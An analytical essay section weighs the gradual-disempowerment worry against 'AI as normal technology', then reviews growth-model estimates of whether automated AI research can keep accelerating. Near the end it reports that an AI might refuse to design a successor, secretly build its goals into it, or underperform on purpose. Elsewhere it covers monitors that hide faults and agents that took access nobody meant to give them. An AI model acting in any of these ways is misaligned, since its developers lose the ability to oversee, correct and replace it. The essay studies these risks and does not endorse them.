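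*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting claim that institutions now serve people fairly well. It cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. The study found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. The essay concludes that weak institutions would let dependence on AI grow faster and deeper.

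Gilens and Page's finding concerns citizens' influence on policy, so it does not show how much they gained from being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It does suggest that votes are a poor substitute for that leverage. If majorities already lose most of their disagreements with elites while the economy depends on their labour, they would have less to bargain with once it no longer did.

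## The view that people and institutions will stay in charge

Some people expect humans to stay in control of AI because societies have slowed, regulated or abandoned other technologies that once looked unstoppable. They think AI will spread through working life slowly enough for courts, regulators and managers to adapt. Others accept that AI may advance very fast but expect people to govern it with the help of other AI systems.

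### Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he had extrapolated from the technology alone and left out everyone who might resist, regulate or redirect it. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid studied technology and society at the University of California, Berkeley.

Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a small reactor in every home. As late as 1974, experts forecast some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Protests, regulation, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had drastically slowed the industry.

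In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid added that slow institutions can be useful when speed is the danger. If old institutions failed to cope with a new technology, they argued, people could create others, as they did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They also thought a warning like Joy's could prevent the disaster it described by prompting people to act.

Brown and Duguid argued that bots would complement people rather than rival them. Their reasons were that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. Current AI models learn from text and from practice, hold long conversations and write software, so this part of their reply is no longer reassuring.

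Brown and Duguid's point about society has held up better, though the example of nuclear power may make it look stronger than it is. A reactor is large, expensive and easy to find, and it needs enriched uranium. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI has no such physical bottleneck. They also complain that the US federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that rival camps support, such as transparency rules and audits. Brown and Duguid did say that controlling technology would take "very hard work," and much of that work remains undone in the United States.

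They also relied on people's ability to switch machines off, writing that a computer user who fears a virus can ultimately disconnect from the network or shut the machine down. In a footnote they conceded that rich societies had become "remarkably dependent" on computer networks. They did not pursue this because they were mainly answering Joy's fears about self-replicating machines, so they left Kaczynski's point about dependence, which Joy had quoted, largely unanswered.

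### Why AI might spread slowly

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since given a fuller account of how society holds technology back. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

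They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products and change how they work. For the electricity utility described earlier, researchers might need a month to invent a better way of predicting demand, and a supplier might need two years to turn it into control software that still works in a storm. The utility would then have to retrain its operators, rewrite its contracts and satisfy a regulator, and someone would have to settle who pays if the software causes a blackout. Better AI could shorten the month of research to a day and leave most of the rest as slow as before.

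Electricity spread this way. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around production lines.

Each stage has its own delays. A product has to be reliable as well as capable, and few people would keep a food-delivery app that worked only 80 percent of the time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Cotra summarises another of Narayanan's arguments, that the makers of self-driving cars can't fix failures until they happen on real roads, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Changes to law and organisation are the least predictable, because many people have to agree on them. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see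 the problems the delay causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can kill people or ruin lives. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

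Research on intensive care fits this account. According to a journal estimate quoted in *the deployment has already happened*, fewer than 2 percent of published AI algorithms for intensive care reach the bedside, mainly because hospitals lack the infrastructure and procedures to use them. But the same essay warns that deployment and validation are moving at different speeds, so hospitals may not be cautious about everything they do adopt.

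### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or how much it can change in the world. Power depends partly on the access and authority people give the system. A program might predict grid failures better than any engineer and still be unable to open a circuit breaker, because the utility lets it only read data. In "AGI is not a milestone," a 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence, they use this distinction to reject the idea that AI could reach a level of ability beyond which people cannot stay in control.

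*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay that compares the rival views, explains why they lead to different policies. People who think capability almost automatically brings power try to control very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor look for safety in the institutions, incentives and rules that determine how much power a capable system gets. They want many of the limits to lie outside the AI, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

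This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a clever enough machine will take what it needs. It is incomplete, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got access that nobody had meant to give them. It is weaker still against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to hand over the power themselves. For example, if software prevents more blackouts when it has access to the circuit breakers, the utility has a reason to grant that access.

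Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that managers, courts and regulators can intervene each time someone uses AI, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. That would preserve human control only if the people in those jobs could still refuse the AI's advice. In the earlier example of two building-materials companies, one company's managers could refuse a contract, but the company lost money by keeping those managers.

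The two authors are least sure of their view when it comes to self-improving AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. They did not expect it to produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie partly outside its technical design. In a footnote, they added that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, but he still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

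Others also distinguish better models from a changed society. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that AI will help models improve faster but doubts that better models will remove the social and economic barriers to using them. *Lossy self-improvement* goes further and argues that friction will weaken the self-improvement loop itself.

### Whether AI is already spreading too fast

Critics answer that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with the claim that adoption is slow. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. At OpenAI, AI agents already do more workdays of work than the research staff does. Even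 hospitals now routinely use predictive models, according to Scientific American, and some are trying agents that could adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency-room queue with little human input.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a tool without changing how they work. In the guide they point out that ChatGPT took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users tried one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

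In a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan cited a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is 12 to 84 minutes for the average worker.

Those figures date from 2025 or earlier and probably understate current use. Broader economic conditions in May 2026 still supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted their argument about jobs, noting that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and pay were rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

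However, economic statistics measure delegation poorly. A bank could let software make all its lending decisions without dismissing anyone or changing national output. The evidence suggests that AI spreads quickly where people can use it without permission and test its work in minutes, as in programming, and more slowly where it needs approval and new procedures. That supports a delay of "decades" for some hospital decisions, but not for the whole economy. As *ai is not normal technology* argues, a gradual start also does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

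Slow adoption does not stop attackers, who can use a new model without retraining staff or asking a regulator. Thompson rejects the "normal" view of risk partly because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip the slow stages, and they base this part of their case on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They cite automated bug-finding software, which found some flaws far better than unaided people could and was freely available to criminals. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems under test, and security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

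### Using AI to govern AI

If AI does spread quickly, people might still keep up by using AI to watch it. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had worked with Brown and Duguid at Xerox, set out one way to do this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get very general abilities from many separate services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of those tasks could be developing new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system improving itself. People could also have one service propose a plan, another look for faults in it and a third predict its effects, and then decide for themselves.

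AI companies have followed only part of this description. They divide research among many agents, but most of those agents run on the same few general-purpose models. Drexler wanted to build limits into each service, but the limits are now often permissions and instructions placed around a system that could do much more.

*Self-Improving AI* (2025) makes a more recent case for this kind of partnership. According to the paper, AI will far surpass people on every measured task in the long run, and letting it improve itself without guidance is dangerous. The paper therefore recommends that people and AI do the research together in the time that remains. Narayanan ended the July 2026 talk with a similar hope, which he called human and AI "co-superintelligence."

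Suppose the utility's control software makes a decision every four seconds, or 21,600 a day. At five minutes each, checking one day's decisions would take 1,800 hours, so the utility would need 225 engineers working eight-hour shifts. A second AI could review every decision as it happened and send the 20 strangest to an engineer, with an explanation in plain language. The engineer could check those in less than two hours. The regulator could use a third system to replay past storms, forecast where the software might fail and draft a rule to prevent those failures. Officials would then debate the rule and vote on it.

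Even people who expect humans to stay in charge disagree about how much AI can improve human forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, because those teams already come close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If AI clearly beat such teams, the prediction would be wrong, but AI's forecasts would also be more useful to the people who govern it.

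### Whether people can trust the helper

The engineer at the utility sees only the decisions that the second AI passes on. If that AI misses or hides a fault, the engineer spends two hours reviewing decisions that look fine and doesn't know that anything is wrong. The problem of trust would then have moved from the software that runs the grid to the software that monitors it.

Defenders can reply that people do not have to trust the helper on everything. The utility could buy its checker from a rival supplier and also have an engineer examine 50 randomly chosen decisions a day, which would still fit into one shift. If one decision in 100 were faulty, the engineer would have a 97 percent chance of coming across at least one faulty decision within a week. If only one in 10,000 were faulty, the chance would be about 3 percent. Random checks can show whether the helper is generally honest and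 competent, but they are a poor defence against a rare fault that blacks out a city. They also require engineers who can still recognise a bad decision, so the utility would have to pay to maintain skills it no longer used every day.

More checkers would help only if they had different blind spots. Narayanan and Kapoor found a related problem when they had AI write programs repeatedly until an automatic check accepted one. In many realistic settings, if the check was even slightly imperfect, results began to get worse after about ten attempts, because each new attempt was another chance for a wrong program to pass.

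Drexler's bounded services might reduce this danger, because a checker that keeps no memory and controls nothing has less opportunity to deceive. But it can still make mistakes, so experiments are needed to find out how well AI-assisted oversight works.

### Points of fact that divide the three positions

1. **Acceleration:** Can automated AI research keep getting faster, or will harder problems and shortages of computing power slow it down?
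2. **Progress inside AI companies:** How much faster has AI made research so far, and which parts of the work still depend on people?
3. **Delegation in finance:** Which decisions do machines already make, and can anyone overrule them in time?
4. **Delegation in energy and industry:** Do physical danger and regulation slow the handover as much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect?
5. **Dependence:** When people stop doing a job, do they keep enough skill and equipment to take it back, and at what cost?
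6. **Oversight:** Can people set the aims of a system they do not understand, notice its failures and correct them, and does help from other AI systems make this easier?
7. **Restraint:** Would companies and governments slow down while they still could, even if a rival might gain from the delay?

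## Can AI research that runs itself keep getting faster?

In 2013, Yudkowsky did not think anyone could yet calculate how strongly an AI could improve itself. Economists have since tried to estimate this by treating AI research like research into crops or computer chips, where more researchers find more ideas but each new idea takes more work than the last. Automated research would keep getting faster if the extra researchers more than made up for the extra work. By some estimates so far they would, and by others they would not.

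### The growth model

Let *A* stand for the quality of a company's AI software, for example how much useful work the company gets out of each unit of computing power. Let *E* stand for the research labour that goes into improving the software, whether people or machines supply it. The model that Chan and colleagues use gives the speed of improvement as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which *A* grows. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, the same number of researchers improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better, and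 the company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

At present *E* depends mainly on how many people a company employs. After full automation it would depend on *A*. A company that made its AI twice as cheap to run could run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers, so *E* would equal k · A, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

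Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = c · A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays the same if the two are equal. Economists express this comparison as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

This version leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also fits lower running costs better than other kinds of improvement, because lower costs directly allow more automated researchers. For software that makes each researcher smarter instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a gain in ability is equivalent to a proportional gain in numbers, which they call "potentially questionable." Ord describes the result as a model of a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming smarter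 whenever that worked better.

### Two worked examples

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from past AI research, which makes *r* about 1.39. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes only about 76 percent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double about 8.5 times. Nine doublings take

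4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Now suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 23 percent longer than the one before (a factor of 2^0.3), and nine doublings take about nine years.

| Doubling of *A* | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
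| Third | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine together | 17 | 107 |

In both cases the software ends up 512 times as good as at the start. A value of *r* below 1 slows progress but does not stop it.

Both examples also start from today's pace. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the huge automated workforce Chan and colleagues expect would probably cause a jump in the pace of progress before any of these doublings began. Progress would then be much faster than it is now whatever the value of *r*, which determines only whether it keeps accelerating after that.

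The λ value of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord gives λ a maximum of 1 because people working at the same time get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the acceleration would disappear. However, past data determine *r*, the ratio of λ to β, more precisely than either number alone. With λ at 1 and *r* still at 1.39, β would be 0.72, and progress would take about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times faster. The timing is therefore less sensitive to λ than to *r*.

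### Estimates of r from past research

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of AI and computer science and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

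Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate was 1.89 for language models (90 percent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for the third area was 0.38 to 2.71, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a central value of 0.83 for computer chess, which would mean a slowdown.

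These figures depend on rough measures of effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. If they defined an area too narrowly, they missed researchers in related areas whose work also helped, and their estimate of *r* is wrong unless the numbers of counted and missed researchers grew at the same rate.

The growth of computing power is a more serious problem, because it probably makes the estimates too high. AI companies were buying many more chips during the years that the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains on big computers than on small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, as assumed in the model, research effort might achieve less than it has in the past.

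*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a shortage of computing power could stop progress altogether. Suppose an AI's capability equals the computing power used in training multiplied by either that same number or the quality of the algorithm, whichever is smaller. With computing power at 10, raising the algorithm's quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company buys more computers. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that progress would stop this way. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit big computers because their computers kept getting bigger, and an AI with a fixed number of chips could look for algorithms that work well with that number.

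Other omissions make the estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training. They also treat a smarter researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, although a genius may be able to do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors, and economists have tested economic models of this kind only on fields that grew by a few percent a year.

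### Harder ideas

The exponent β already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and there is strong evidence outside AI that they do. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that computer hardware, farming and drug development all needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI research has also used up some of its easy gains. For example, engineers can remove duplicated text from a training dataset only once.

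Automated researchers may run out of easy ideas sooner than people do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This was one narrow task, and a better agent might find ideas these agents missed. But the result suggests that running more copies of the same AI is a poor substitute for using a better one.

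### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with an idea for improving a model usually has to train a smaller model to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that such experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs 10 percent. If automation gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, they would have a thousand times as many ideas to test on the same chips.

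How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how leading AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative prices of the two changed. Their two ways of calculating the answer gave conflicting results.

One calculation treated all research computing power alike. Computing power had become cheaper relative to salaries, and companies had bought far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if staff and computers can easily replace each other. If so, extra automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

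The other calculation counted only the experiments the companies could afford to run at close to the size of the largest training runs. Those runs had grown so much that experiments near their size had not become cheaper. By this measure, companies seemed to need staff and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, so a shortage of chips would prevent a software-driven explosion.

The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to teach researchers anything useful. The more hopeful calculation applies if small tests reliably predict what will work in a large model, and the other applies if ideas often succeed in small models but fail in large ones. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, though they note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests.

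Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. That solves the problem only if useful experiments stay the same size. If they have to grow with the best models, the larger experiments use up the compute saved, and the company can run no more of them than before.

The supply of chips could also grow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if the software loop were too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, AI could still cause one by improving chip designs and chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues add that better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. These loops would run more slowly than the software loop, so people would have more time to react.

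### Data

Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for AI systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly solved these problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The same method suits AI research because an agent can change training code, run it and see whether the resulting model is better. An agent doing biology would have to wait for experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

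AI could therefore become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to accelerate. An AI might halve the cost of its own training every month and still be no better at running a utility's grid through a storm, because nobody can stage thousands of storms for it to practise on. The systems people depend on might change far more slowly than the research.

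The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. If so, automated researchers could improve a model only as fast as they could produce good training data. Filtering text from the internet seems to give a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design new practice problems, and that supply might keep growing.

### Tasks that resist automation

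A single task that AI cannot improve may limit overall progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process to 5 units, the total falls from 100 to 55, which makes training almost twice as efficient. Even cutting that process to nothing would only double the original efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts," in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining process.

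*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a model around this problem. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The new model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

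Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for research to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. More capable AI can take over those tasks, but unless efficiency also improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By Tadepalli's calculation, each time this horizon doubles, AI can do about 60 percent of the research work that had still required people. That gives capability a return of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough for research to keep getting faster. The return for efficiency is much closer to 1. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year,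 while the staff of leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4, and the ratio of those growth rates is 1.07.

Tadepalli then ran simulations that varied each number within the range of published estimates, and research kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure, since nearly half the uncertainty came from the rate of efficiency progress. Research never kept accelerating in simulations that used the slowest fifth of values for that rate, but it did in 85 percent of those that used the fastest fifth.

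The figure of 1.07 also depends on counting only staff as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs, including computing power, have roughly tripled each year. At that rate, Tadepalli's return on efficiency would fall to about 0.84, which is too low for acceleration. The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could make acceleration harder. It does not allow for full automation or for AI that chooses research directions better than any person, either of which could make acceleration easier.

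### Long training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more. To progress ten times faster than it does now, a company would have to double the quality of its software about every two weeks. If it finished a new model only every three months, each model would have to be about a hundred times as good as the last. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving a finished model with further training, and more efficient methods can shorten the main run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can help.

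Ord treats this delay, the time it takes to go once around the loop, as central to the question, and calls it the generation time. He shows why it matters with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

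That can happen only because each round takes half as long as the one before. If every round took at least a month, only twelve would fit into a year, and no finite improvement per round could add up to an infinite one. Progress could still be faster than exponential. Economists' equations can hide this difference because they treat improvement as continuous, with no time passing between one AI and the next. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with the ones above.)

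Ord thinks every kind of loop has a minimum duration. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains soon run out. Improving the initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

He thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI shortens each round, then continue at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off. He does not find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

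It may also be impossible to recognise an explosion from its early stages. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the figures would fit both a runaway process and a curve that never runs away. Ord concludes that measuring *r* over a short period provides some evidence but cannot show for certain whether growth will run away. He suggests that companies should have to report their generation times.

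### Whether the loop is strong enough today

The growth model describes research after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the present loop, with people still doing much of the work, could sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three numbers: the effect of extra research effort on software, the effect of better software on AI, and the effect of better AI on research effort. If the product is above 1, the loop can sustain itself.

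They put the effect of research effort on software at about 1, because software quality and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This number is the same as *r*, so by their estimate even fully automated research would be right at the threshold for getting faster. They put the effect of software on AI at 6.5, measuring AI by a combined test score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The effect of better AI on research effort then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the three effects to multiply to at least 1. This means an AI that scored one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

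Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 percent per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic's engineers that AI made them four times as productive, over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does well, and that the most impressive results obscure sharply diminishing returns. Companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up their present pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam still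 expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Much of the difference could come from the productivity figure. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that range replaces the fourfold figure in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the gain per point falls to between 2 and 4 percent, and the loop is roughly three and a half to seven times too weak. Both ranges rely on people's own estimates of their productivity, so neither is a firm basis for a forecast.

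Naam's estimate is a good reason to doubt that a runaway process has already begun, but it is a weaker guide to what happens after more automation. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. The loop could strengthen quite suddenly if companies gave models those abilities, but Naam's estimate might hold for years if they could not.

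In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith questions whether debates about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion. He wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay, which he published, that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably surpass people in most others without such an explosion.

### Thorstad's philosophical critique

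In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not met the burden of proof. They expect AI to improve at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses human intelligence. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He doubts it because ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, and physical resources are limited. He also points out that in games such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

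Thorstad then examines the main philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion. One, from the philosopher David Chalmers, assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that this is the very claim proponents need to prove.

The growth model is an attempt to replace Chalmers's assumption with a measurement. Its central estimates for language models give some support to the view that AI research can keep getting faster, but because of the wide intervals and the problem with computing power, the evidence is still not as strong as Thorstad demands.

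Ord responds to the point about chess by noting that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength. When a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so steady gains in rating are not evidence of slow progress. But this does not much help those who expect AI research to keep getting faster, because they have no better reason to measure progress by odds than skeptics have to measure it by rating.

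The argument from physical limits also depends on how far away the limits are. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1. If that happened only after nine doublings, AI would by then be 512 times more efficient, and the warnings about lost control would still apply. Thorstad's case weakens Good's prediction that machines would leave human intelligence far behind more than it weakens the narrower claim that AI could make several years of progress in one year.

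### Salib's argument that AI would hold back

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself might have a reason not to. People fear highly capable AI because it might have different goals from theirs and be strong enough to override them. An AI that built a stronger successor would run the same risk. Unless it knew how to make the successor share its goals, its safest course would be not to build one.

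Suppose a utility's AI has acquired the goal of preventing blackouts, and its developer asks it to design a replacement. A small error in training could produce a replacement that puts saving fuel ahead of preventing blackouts. The replacement would be better at achieving its goals, and the old system could not stop it. If the old system recognized this risk, it would have a reason to refuse to design the replacement.

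The argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals of its own and acts to protect them. A research agent that just does the tasks people give it would have no such reason to refuse, and developers would probably retrain or replace one that did. An AI with lasting goals could still make changes that seemed unlikely to affect them, such as reducing its running costs, and in the growth model those changes are enough to keep the loop going. It might even build a successor because it expected a rival to build one first.

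An AI that did have such goals might secretly build them into its successor, if it thought it could, rather than refuse openly. Chan and colleagues fear this "poisoning". The AI might instead do poor research on purpose, which its developers could easily mistake for ideas becoming harder to find.

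## What has been measured inside AI companies

Much of the disagreement between Cunningham et al. and Naam may stem from employees' own estimates of how productive AI makes them. METR tried to improve on these estimates in 2026 by spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic. It concluded that AI had probably already sped up the company's progress substantially, but it could not publish most of its evidence.

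### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with about fifteen employees and on internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

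The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Some of the models in this comparison were never released to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the released models alone, Mythos Preview could look like a single large jump, after which progress returned to normal. The newer internal models continue the faster trend, so a lasting change looks more likely.

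The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty varies across test questions. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

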